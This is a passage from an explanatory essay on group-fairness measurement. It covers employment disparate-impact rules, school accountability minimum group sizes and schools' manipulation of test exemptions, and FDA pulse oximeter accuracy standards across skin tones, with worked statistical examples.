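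The lawyers' main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam on which white candidates did better than others, then discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court ruled that discarding them was itself discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit. The case shows one employer changing a decision for fear of being sued over a disparity, but it doesn't show how common this is. The city also had not tried to avoid recruiting minority candidates or recording their race.

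The opinion did not repeal the Guidelines, which the Office of Legal Counsel itself described as "still in effect today". Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the opinion lacks the force of law. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed the Guidelines from its rules for federal hiring. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that this change took effect on 31 July 2026 and predicts little impact on private employers.

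The EEOC plans to withdraw the Guidelines in two steps, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The agency projected a final rule on the interpretive part for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Even on that timetable, the four-fifths rule remains in place for private employers in early December 2026. Repealing the record-keeping part is a separate proposal that must first go through public comment. Neither repeal would change Title VII, so rejected applicants could still sue for disparate impact, and state agencies could still bring cases.

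Withdrawing the Guidelines would probably weaken both incentives. Employers would have less to fear from a significant difference, and so less reason to keep their minority applicants few. They would also have less reason to keep records, because the EEOC would no longer have a written policy of drawing an inference from missing ones. Private lawsuits would preserve some of each incentive. National Law Review advises employers to keep collecting the data, but to have lawyers direct the analysis so that it stays confidential. Employers can then check for problems without applicants or researchers seeing the analysis.

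In July, the EEOC (2026) also proposed abolishing the EEO-1 report. Since 1966, private employers with at least 100 workers have had to file this annual count of their staff by job category, sex, race and ethnicity. The commissioners approved the proposal by two votes to one, according to *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026). They argued that the data are unnecessary for enforcing the law and may even promote discrimination. The agency had earlier estimated that the report costs employers about $273 million a year.

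The proposal also matters in New York, because the city's rule defines its audit categories as those that employers must report on the EEO-1. If the federal requirement ends, the city will need to write its own list of groups or risk a dispute over which ones an auditor must count.

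## School ratings that left out small groups

Unlike New York's hiring audits, American school ratings provide evidence of how institutions behave when a measure leaves out small groups. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, signed in 2002, required each state to set a target pass rate for its school tests. A school had to reach the target for all its pupils together and separately for each racial or ethnic group, pupils from low-income families, pupils with disabilities and pupils still learning English. If one group missed the target, the whole school failed.

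*Racial Subgroup Rules in School Accountability Systems* (Kane and Staiger, 2002) describes the penalties. After two years of failure, a school had to let its pupils transfer elsewhere in the district. After five, it had to become a charter school, hand control to a private operator or replace most of its staff. The target had to rise to 100% within twelve years.

The federal law let schools ignore groups of pupils too small "to yield statistically reliable information" but gave no number, so each state chose its own. Education Week (2006) reported that Maryland schools could discount groups of five or fewer, and West Virginia schools groups of 50 or fewer. California's own rating system, which was older than the federal law, also used percentages. A group counted if it had at least 30 pupils and made up at least 15% of the school, or if it had more than 100 pupils. Like the 2% exclusion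 in New York's hiring audits, this rule was a poor guide to reliability, because a group of 40 pupils counted in a school of 200 while a group of 89 in a school of 600 did not.

The law also let states fail a group only when its pass rate was significantly below the target, and many did. Suppose the target is 60%, and 20 of the 40 pupils in a group pass. Adding 1.64 standard errors to their 50% pass rate gives an upper limit of 63%, which is above the target, so the school passes. If 80 of 160 pupils pass, the rate is the same but the upper limit is 56.5%, so the school fails. This is the optimist's metric with pass rate in place of accuracy, so fairness is the default assumption. If every pupil has a 50% chance of passing, a group of 40 meets the standard 68% of the time and a group of 160 only 19%. A minimum group size is even more lenient. With a minimum of 50, the group of 40 could never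 make the school fail, even if none of its pupils passed.

### Why diverse schools failed more often

Kane and Staiger predicted that in many states 50% to 80% of schools might fail, and that schools with several large groups would fail most often. Part of the reason was that average scores really did differ between groups. In North Carolina, 88% of Black pupils in grades 3 to 5 attended a school where Black pupils' average maths score was below the average of the school at the 20th percentile, roughly where most states would set their first targets. A school with enough Black pupils for their scores to be counted separately would therefore usually fail, while a school with the same teaching and results but too few Black pupils could pass.

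School ratings in Texas had already shown how much the cut-off mattered. A school needed a 90% pass rate overall and in every group that counted to earn the state's top rating, "exemplary". In the schools that Kane and Staiger examined, a group counted once it made up 10% of the pupils. The top rating went to 42% of the schools where 9% of pupils were Latino, but to fewer than 20% of the schools where 10% were.

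Chance also made diverse schools less likely to win awards. California paid awards to schools whose scores improved enough, provided that every group large enough to count also improved enough. Kane and Staiger estimated that between 50% and 80% of the variation in yearly score changes was temporary. The causes included which children a school happened to test that year and one-off events such as a bad flu season or a dog barking outside. They compared the rule to flipping a coin for each group and paying only the schools that got heads every time.

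In schools with white, Black and Latino groups, 83% of the white groups, 87% of the Black groups and 90% of the Latino groups met their targets, but only 69% of the schools met all three. If the groups' results had been unrelated, the figure would have been 65%. In 11% of these schools only the white group fell short, so failing the rule did not always mean a school was neglecting minority pupils.

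Diverse schools were at the greatest disadvantage when they were small. Among the smallest fifth of California's elementary schools, 82% of those with one group large enough to count won an award, compared with 47% of those with four or more. The schools with four or more groups had improved slightly more overall, by 36.0 points versus 33.4.

Kane and Staiger considered paying awards in proportion to the share of pupils in groups that met their targets, so a school would get 75% of the money if those groups made up 75% of its pupils. That would reduce the coin-flip problem, but it would have the same weakness as Kearns and colleagues' share-weighted score, since a school could neglect its smallest group and lose little of the award. Kane and Staiger preferred to abolish group targets, partly because they found no sign that the targets helped anyone.

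### The 2006 count

In April 2006 the Associated Press estimated that the minimums left about 1.9 million pupils, or one test score in 14, out of the racial breakdowns (*Some minority students left out of state counts*, Lawrence Journal-World). The minimums were seven times as likely to exclude a minority pupil's score as a white pupil's. They left out less than 2% of white children's scores, roughly 10% of Black and Hispanic children's, more than a third of Asian children's and nearly half of American Indian children's.

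AP calculated its total by applying each state's current minimum group size to enrolment figures for 2003–04, so the total would have been the same if every school had behaved perfectly. A group spread thinly across many schools will fall below the minimum in most of them. AP did not look for manipulation by schools, and its figures contain no evidence of any.

The states were more to blame, because they chose the minimums and could benefit from reporting fewer failing schools. Nearly two dozen had obtained federal permission in the previous two years to exclude larger groups. At least ten were asking to change their minimums when the story appeared, as Bass reported in *Education Secretary Margaret Spellings to look closely at loophole*. Oklahoma excluded racial groups of up to 52 pupils, which left one in five of the state's children out of the breakdown, compared with fewer than one in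 100 in Maryland.

Sampling error works the same way in Oklahoma as in Maryland, so reliability alone can't explain minimum group sizes of 52 and five. A state with a wide margin of error has less need for a high minimum, which may explain some of the difference. Ross Wiener of the Education Trust, a group that supported the law, thought the states were asking how to get "politically palatable results". That is plausible given so many requests in so short a time, though each state could also give a respectable reason for its request.

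### What schools did near the cut-off

If schools worked harder for the groups that counted towards their ratings, pupils in those groups should have done better in schools just above the cut-off than in schools just below it. Kane and Staiger found no such difference for Latino pupils at the 10% cut-off in Texas, or for Black or Latino pupils at the 15% cut-off in California. The Texas result is weak evidence, because a school near the cut-off might not have known whether a group would count until after the tests. California schools knew in the autumn, so the lack of a difference there is stronger evidence against extra effort.

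*The Effects of Subgroup-Specific Accountability on Teacher Job Assignments, Turnover, and Attrition*, a later study of the federal law, describes the evidence on whether the law narrowed gaps as mixed. Schools did notice which groups counted toward their ratings. Black teachers were less likely to leave teaching if their school was held accountable for its Black pupils' scores, but those schools were less likely to assign Black pupils to Black teachers the following year.

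A school could also try to keep a group below the cut-off. In a Texas school of 500 with 50 Black pupils, recording one of them under another race would reduce the group to 9.8%, and it would no longer count. If many schools did this, an unusual number would have groups just below 10%. Kane and Staiger saw some evidence of this for Black pupils in Texas, but none for Latino pupils there and none in California. They could not tell whether the Texas schools had changed pupils' recorded race, kept some pupils away on the day of the test, or done neither.

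### Keeping pupils out of the tests

The evidence of manipulation is much stronger where schools could decide who took the test. Deming and colleagues explain that Texas rated its high schools by the pass rate of the lowest-scoring combination of group and subject, such as maths among white pupils. A school could raise this worst-group metric by exempting a few low scorers. If 20 of 30 pupils in the worst group pass, the rate is 67%, but exempting four of the ten who would fail raises it to 77%.

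Deming and colleagues (2016) summarize studies in Texas and elsewhere which found that some schools made weak pupils repeat ninth grade, classified them as eligible for special education, exempted them from the test in other ways, or encouraged them to drop out.

Choi studied what happened when Texas began including special-education pupils in its school ratings. The data linked the school records of all Texas public school pupils from 1994 to 2019 to their later education and employment. Choi used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in a group affected by a new rule with the change in other groups over the same period. Once these pupils' scores counted, schools exempted more of them from the tests, especially those with low past scores. The exemptions led to fewer high school graduations and less employment in adulthood.

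Texas had changed the metric to make schools pay attention to a neglected group, and schools responded by collecting less data on it. They gained because the rating left out untested pupils, not because of a minimum group size, so the rating failed the first half of incentive compatibility. Counting every exempted pupil as a fail would have removed the gain, but it would also have punished schools for exempting children who could not sit the test.

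### Privacy and chance

One of state officials' two main defences of minimum group sizes was privacy. AP's story gives the example of a school with 2,000 white pupils and nine Hispanic ones. If none of the nine passed and the school published a pass rate of 0% for Hispanic pupils, everyone would know that each of them had failed.

The other defence was that results for small groups are unreliable. Suppose the target is 60% and each of the nine pupils has a 70% chance of passing. Without a margin of error, the group would miss the target 27% of the time, while a group of 30 would miss it 8% of the time. A school could lose its staff after repeated failures, so it had good reason to object to being judged on the results of nine children.

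Officials also pointed out that the pupils' scores still counted towards the school's overall pass rate, and sometimes towards their group's results for the district or state. FairTest, an organisation critical of standardised testing, called the dispute "a fake controversy" in *Are Students Not Counted?* But the overall rate offers little protection to nine pupils among 2,009. If all nine failed, the rate would fall by less than half a percentage point.

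Privacy is a better reason to withhold a group's pass rate from the public than to leave it out of the school's rating, because a state can use a figure it keeps confidential. Many states have since separated the decision about what to publish from the decision about what to count.

### The rules since 2015

The Every Student Succeeds Act replaced No Child Left Behind in 2015. States still choose the minimum group size, but they must explain how it is statistically sound and use the same number for every group (Sigman, 2018, *Minimum N-Size Requirements Under ESSA*). Kansas had earlier used 40 for pupils with disabilities and 30 for racial groups. The act also forbids the federal education secretary from prescribing a number (Education Week, 2016).

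The consequences are also milder. When a group consistently does badly, the state identifies the school for targeted support, and the school may receive federal improvement money. The school therefore risks less when a group becomes large enough to count.

All4Ed's *N-Size in ESSA State Plans* (2018) lists the minimums for the 50 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico.

| Minimum group size for judging schools | Number of plans |
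|---|---|
| 10 | 16 |
| 11 to 16 | 6 |
| 20 | 19 |
| 25 | 3 |
| 30 | 8 |

Oklahoma, which had once ignored groups of up to 52 students, had lowered its minimum group size to 10. Half of the state plans set a lower minimum for publishing a group's results than for judging a school by them. New York, for example, published results for groups of five or more but judged schools only on groups of 30 or more. Privacy cannot be the reason for the higher minimum in those states, because they already published results for smaller groups.

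*Complicating “Statistical Soundness”* (2025), an analysis of the approved plans, found that states justified their minimum group sizes by past practice, other states' choices and consultation with interested parties, as well as by statistics. Statistics could not have settled the choice, because the standard error shrinks smoothly as a group grows, with no sudden change at 10, 20 or 30.

Minimum group sizes still unintentionally exclude some groups. The Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the federal education department, looked at which schools states had identified for support because of their pupils with disabilities. Elementary and high schools more often had too few of these pupils taking the tests, so states were less likely to identify them than middle schools, even where the pupils did no better. The likely reason is that states test every grade from third to eighth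 but usually only one in high school. If each grade has 20 pupils with disabilities, a middle school with three grades tests 60 of them and a high school tests 20.

Recent federal waivers have barely changed the minimums. The Trump administration has invited states to ask for relief from parts of the law, and eight had obtained a waiver under this programme by 30 October 2026, according to a department press release in The Highland County Press. Most of the flexibility concerns money. Separately, 30 states can now waive funding requirements for local districts, as Klein (2026) reports in *Ed. Dept. Has Now Granted 30 States Some Federal Funding Flexibility*.

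PBS reported that Indiana's waiver was the first from this administration to change how a state rates schools. In its approval letter, the U.S. Department of Education (2026) let Indiana give academic measures less weight in high school ratings but did not mention group size. None of the state requests that Klein (2026) listed in March in *See Which States Want Ed. Dept.'s OK to Change Testing* mentioned group size either.

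A state can change its minimum group size by amending its plan, without a waiver, because the law leaves the choice to the state. In January 2025 the U.S. Department of Education (2025) approved New York's request to lower its minimum from 30 to 20, and the new system took effect in the 2025–26 school year. The lower minimum meant that more groups would count, whereas many states twenty years earlier had sought changes that would make fewer groups count.

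### Schools cannot recruit a larger sample

A developer whose model fails for lack of data can often test more people from the group, but a public school mostly takes the children who live nearby and cannot easily find another 30 Native American pupils. This makes a test that presumes unfairness harder to justify for schools. With a target of 60% and a group of ten pupils, a test based on exact limits would require nine of them to pass. A group whose members each had a 70% chance of passing would fail to meet that requirement 85% of the time.

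A school can influence how it classifies its pupils and which of them it tests, and researchers found manipulation in both. An outside body that checks exemptions and test-day attendance would therefore do more good than a reward for collecting data.

A state can enlarge the sample by combining results across years and grades. Education Next's *How State ESSA Accountability Plans Can Shine a Statistically Sound Light* finds that this would bring most pupils into the ratings, though the smallest groups might also have to be merged with others. Ten pupils a year become 30 over three years, which cuts the standard error by about 40%. Alaska applies its minimum of 10 to three years of combined data. But combining years makes ratings slower to change, because a school that starts to fail a group this year will still have two better years in its average.

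Arkansas has added a measure that avoids the problem of group size in a different way. Under changes that the U.S. Department of Education (2026) approved in July, a school's grade depends partly on the progress of the quarter of its pupils who had the lowest scores the year before. Every school has such a quarter, and no school can shrink it below a cut-off by reclassifying pupils. But if a school's few Black pupils had average scores the year before and then make poor progress, the measure will miss most of them because they are outside that quarter.

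## Pulse oximeters and required numbers of dark-skinned participants

A company that makes medical devices decides how many people from each group to test, whereas a public school cannot recruit more pupils from a small group. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed a test for pulse oximeters that no company can pass without data on many dark-skinned people. The FDA's current test gives companies no reason to collect more than a minimum of such data.

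A pulse oximeter usually sits on a fingertip and uses light to estimate oxygen saturation, which indicates how much oxygen the blood carries (FDA, *Pulse Oximeters*). It shines red and infrared light into the finger, and oxygen-rich blood absorbs the two in different proportions from oxygen-poor blood. Skin pigment also absorbs light, which can make the reading too high. Analysing blood from an artery gives a more reliable figure but requires putting a needle into the artery.

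### Low oxygen behind a normal reading

In a 2020 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Sjoding and colleagues compared pulse oximeter readings with arterial blood tests. When the oximeter showed an oxygen saturation of 92% to 96%, the blood test showed less than 88%, a dangerously low level, in 11.7% of cases for Black patients and 3.6% for white patients. Doctors call this occult (hidden) hypoxemia. *The Silent Saboteur*, a medical teaching case that cites these figures, describes how a hospital may send home a Black patient who has a reading of 92% but needs oxygen.

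Later studies found smaller differences in the same direction. Henry and colleagues estimated the probability of occult hypoxemia at 6.2% for Black hospital patients and 3.6% for white ones, according to the review *Impacts of Skin Color and Hypoxemia on Noninvasive Assessment*. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children*, a study of 1,061 patients, found rates of 9.6% for Black children and 5.8% for white children. The oximeters read an average of 4.3 points too high for Black children and 3.5 points too high for white children. The average errors differed by only 0.8 points, but the rate of missed cases was about 66% higher for Black children.

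It is less clear how much worse Black patients fare as a result. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, found that patients with occult hypoxemia fairly consistently do worse than others, but it found too few comparable studies to draw firm conclusions about racial disparities in the harm.

The problem also affects the diagnosis of sleep apnea, in which breathing repeatedly weakens or stops during sleep. Sleep clinics often use falls in oxygen to judge how severe it is. Researchers at Mass General Brigham identified breathing events from airflow, then checked which ones an oxygen-based rule would count. The rule caught about 20% fewer of these events in Black participants than in white participants, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026). An error that grows as oxygen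 drops could explain this result, and laboratory studies have found larger differences by skin colour at low saturations. A constant error can't explain it, because an oximeter that always read 3 points too high would still show the full size of each fall.

### One error figure for everyone

Under the FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* (2013), the guidance now in use, a company tests its device on at least 10 healthy volunteers and collects at least 200 pairs of readings. Each pair consists of an oximeter reading, SpO₂, and the saturation of a blood sample taken at the same time, SaO₂. The company summarises the errors in one number, the accuracy root mean square:

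Arms = √(average of (SpO₂ − SaO₂)²).

The FDA gives 3.0 points as the typical upper limit on root-mean-square error (Arms) for clip sensors, and 3.5 for ear clips and for sensors that measure reflected light. The FDA explained in a 2023 discussion paper that an Arms of 3 means about two thirds of readings are within 3 points of the blood value and about 95% are within 6.

At least two volunteers or 15% of the total, whichever is larger, must be "darkly pigmented". The FDA did not specify a scale for deciding who qualifies, or limit how much worse the device may perform for them.

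Suppose a company tests 20 people, three of them with dark skin. For the other 17, the oximeter is right on average and its errors have a standard deviation of 2 points. For the three, it reads 4 points too high on average, with the same scatter. Their Arms alone would be √(4² + 2²), or about 4.5. But the pooled figure is

√(0.85 × 2² + 0.15 × (4² + 2²)) = √6.4 = 2.5,

so the device passes a limit of 3.0. It would still pass if it read 5.7 points too high for the three.

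The pooled figure weights each group's squared error by the group's share of the readings, much like Kearns and colleagues' share-weighted score, so it gets worse as the company recruits more dark-skinned people.

| Share of volunteers with dark skin | Pooled Arms |
|---|---|
| 15% | 2.5 |
| 25% | 2.8 |
| 30% | 3.0 |
| 50% | 3.5 |

The oximeter is the same in every row, but it fails when the study has equal numbers of dark- and light-skinned volunteers. If it worked equally well for everyone, the expected pooled figure would be the same in every row, and the company would still gain nothing by recruiting more dark-skinned volunteers. A company could expect to benefit from recruiting them only if its oximeter worked better on dark skin. The pooled figure therefore fails the first half of incentive compatibility.

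Requiring equal numbers would not have solved the problem, because the company could recalibrate the device to read 2 points lower for everyone. It would then read 2 points too low for lighter-skinned people and 2 points too high for darker-skinned people. The pooled Arms would be √(2² + 2²), or 2.8, whatever the mix of volunteers, so the device would pass despite a 4-point difference between the groups.

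FDA reviewers could have noticed such a problem, because companies were also supposed to submit error plots for individual volunteers. But three people are too few to establish whether it exists. If people's average errors vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the estimated difference between a group of 3 and a group of 17 has a margin of error of about 1.8 points. Ferryman and colleagues checked whether companies had followed the 2013 guidance, and Sleep Review's headline about their analysis was that few manufacturers test for skin tone bias.

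### The 2025 draft

The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft issued on 7 January 2025, would replace the earlier guidance.

| | 2013 guidance | 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | At least 10 | At least 150 |
| Pairs of readings | At least 200 | At least 3,000 |
| Volunteers with dark skin | Two or 15%, whichever is more | At least 25% in the darkest of three bands |
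| Measure of skin tone | None named | Colour scale and colorimeter |
| Overall Arms | Typically up to 3.0 or 3.5 points | Below 3 points |
| Difference in average error by skin tone | No limit | Below 1.5 or 3.5 points, depending on saturation |

Volunteers are first sorted into three bands by comparing their foreheads with the Monk Skin Tone scale, a chart of ten shades. The bands are shades 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10, and each must contain at least a quarter of the volunteers, or 38 people in a trial of 150. Each band must be at least 40% men and at least 40% women.

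Matching a forehead to a chart is a matter of judgement, so the company also measures the skin with a colorimeter. This gives a lightness value, L*, and a value for how yellow or blue the skin is, b*. The two determine the individual typology angle:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*).

Darker skin has a lower angle. With an L* of 30 and a b* of 15, for example, the ITA is −53°. At least half the people in the darkest band must have an ITA of −50° or less, so a company can't fill that band with people near its lighter edge. The FDA also recommends measuring the ITA where the sensor's light enters the skin, since a fingertip can be lighter or darker than a forehead.

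The company then calculates each band's average error, which the FDA calls bias. The largest difference between any two bands must be below 3.5 points when the true saturation is between 70% and 85%, and below 1.5 points when it is higher. The same limits apply to the change in average error across 100 degrees of ITA. This second check uses each person's exact skin colour, so it doesn't depend on where the FDA drew the lines between bands.

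### A limit on the confidence bound

The FDA recommends that companies show all three results (overall accuracy, the difference between bands and the change with ITA) "with statistical significance". They can use a one-sided test at the 2.5% level or a 95% confidence interval that lies within the limit. A measured difference of 1.4 points could therefore still fail the 1.5-point limit, because the limit applies to the confidence bound. Under the draft, as with the pessimist's metric and equivalence testing, a device is presumed unfair until the company shows otherwise.

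The next table shows why the choice matters. It assumes a limit of 1.5 points, 50 lighter-skinned volunteers, and average errors that vary between people with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. For simplicity, it compares only two groups, with a true difference between them of 0.5 points for the good device and 2 points for the poor one. The chances of passing come from a normal approximation, not from the FDA.

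| Dark-skinned volunteers | Limit on the estimate, good device | Limit on the estimate, poor device | Limit on the bound, good device | Limit on the bound, poor device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 97% | 17% | 46% | under 1% |
| 38 | over 99% | 6% | 87% | under 1% |
| 100 | over 99% | 3% | 97% | under 1% |

When the limit applies to the estimate, the company with the poor device has the best chance of passing if it tests three dark-skinned people, but three are too few for any device to pass when the limit applies to the bound. Under that second rule, the company with the good device almost doubles its chance of passing by testing 38 dark-skinned people instead of 10, and the company with the poor device has to improve it.

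A company facing this limit would probably recruit many dark-skinned volunteers even without a quota, because for a given number of participants the interval is narrowest when the groups are the same size. The quota is still useful because it stops the company from deciding who counts as dark-skinned. Without it, a company could use people with medium-brown skin as its darkest group and leave out the people for whom the device is least accurate.

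The quota would achieve much less without the limit on differences. In the earlier example, the oximeter that read 4 points too high for dark-skinned people had a pooled Arms of 2.8 when they made up a quarter of the volunteers. A company that collected the required data could still have passed without improving the device.

The overall limit on Arms also makes levelling down difficult. Suppose an oximeter sensed skin tone and added 4 points to every reading from lighter skin. The difference between the groups would disappear, but everyone's Arms would be 4.5 and the device would fail.

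Companies would also find it harder to leave out inconvenient results, because the FDA recommends that they include every enrolled volunteer in the analysis and account for missing readings. Texas schools, by contrast, improved their ratings by exempting weak pupils from tests.

### Gaps in the proposed test

The limit on differences covers only average error. An oximeter could be right on average for everyone but give much more scattered readings on dark skin. Suppose the standard deviation of its errors is 2 points for lighter skin and 4 points for darker skin. If a quarter of the volunteers have dark skin, the pooled Arms is 2.6 and average error is the same for both groups, so the device can meet both limits in a large enough trial. Yet about 16% of readings on dark skin would be at least 4 points too high, compared with 2% on lighter skin.

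This is a realistic concern. In *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, a study of American veterans' hospitals, readings for Black patients had both a larger average error and worse precision. A separate Arms limit for each skin-tone band would detect both problems. The FDA recommends error plots that mark each band in a different colour, so a reviewer might notice greater scatter, but the company would not fail because of it.

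The permitted differences are also large enough to affect treatment. If home oxygen requires a reading below 88%, then of two patients whose true saturation is 85%, one with a correct reading qualifies and one whose reading is 3.4 points too high, at 88.4%, does not. The 0.8-point difference in the study of children would have been within even the stricter limit. That study measured sick children, not healthy adults in a laboratory, so it doesn't show that any particular device would pass, but it raises doubts about whether 1.5 points is strict enough.

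Testing on healthy volunteers is also a limitation. In 2022, an FDA advisory panel concluded that factors other than pigment, including weak blood flow, explained some of the difference in performance. A company can use a simulator to test its device for weak blood flow, although the FDA notes in the same draft that simulators may not represent every relevant factor and are unsuitable for evaluating SpO₂ accuracy. A device can therefore pass without being tested on any dark-skinned person with poor circulation.

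The panel also wanted oximeters to be more accurate for everyone, so it proposed a lower limit on Arms. The FDA partly followed this advice. It lowered the limit for ear clips and reflectance sensors from 3.5 to 3 points and applied it to the confidence bound. For ordinary clips, the figure itself stayed at 3.

### Manufacturers' objections and the cost of larger trials

Two trade groups for device makers, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, objected that the draft departs from the international standards it cites, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists. AdvaMed also said the FDA was demanding more clinical testing without sufficient reason and against its own policy of choosing the least burdensome approach.

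A trial needs 15 times as many volunteers and blood samples as before. Each volunteer breathes air with less oxygen than normal until their oxygen saturation falls to about 70%, while staff repeatedly draw blood from an artery. So the larger trial costs companies more money and exposes more healthy people to discomfort and some risk.

But a trial of 10 people can't establish whether an oximeter works equally well on dark skin. If the FDA wants proof of that, companies need many more volunteers, though whether they need 100 or 150 is debatable. Companies can limit the expense by testing similar sensors together, and the FDA may not require a new study for a change that doesn't affect the optics or the calculation of SpO₂.

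Clinicians' reactions were not all critical. A *JAMA* article concluded that new FDA guidance could help with some of the inequities, MedTech Dive reports.

For oximeters already on sale, the FDA recommends that manufacturers collect data on skin tone and submit them for review, which it generally intends to finish within 30 days if the device has not changed. A company whose oximeter passes can state on the packaging that it performs comparably across skin tones, and the FDA plans to publish a list of such devices. But the draft sets no deadline and doesn't require a company without the data to withdraw its product. A company that suspects its older oximeter would fail can therefore skip the study and keep selling the device, though it would lose customers who check the list.

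### Still a draft

The FDA has been slow to finish the guidance. The agency's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed it as "under construction", with the new title *Pulse Oximeters – Assessing Clinical and Scientific Evidence*. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that in October 2026 the agency made a final version a second-tier priority for the following 12 months, which means the FDA will publish it only if resources permit. It appears that no final version had been published by early December, so the 2013 guidance remains in place. Even a final version would not be legally binding, and companies could propose other ways to show that their devices are safe and effective.

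Some companies already advertise performance across skin tones. Medtronic promotes a new processor as supporting more consistent readings in diverse patients. Philips won clearance for a clip sensor with an Arms of 1.6% "across diverse skin tones", according to *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026). That is far better than 3%, but because the figure is pooled, accuracy could still differ between skin tones. If 15% of volunteers had dark skin and errors had a standard deviation of 1.4 points at every skin tone, the device could read an average of 2 points too high for dark-skinned volunteers and still have an Arms of 1.6%. Buyers would need the average error and the scatter for each skin-tone band to rule that out.
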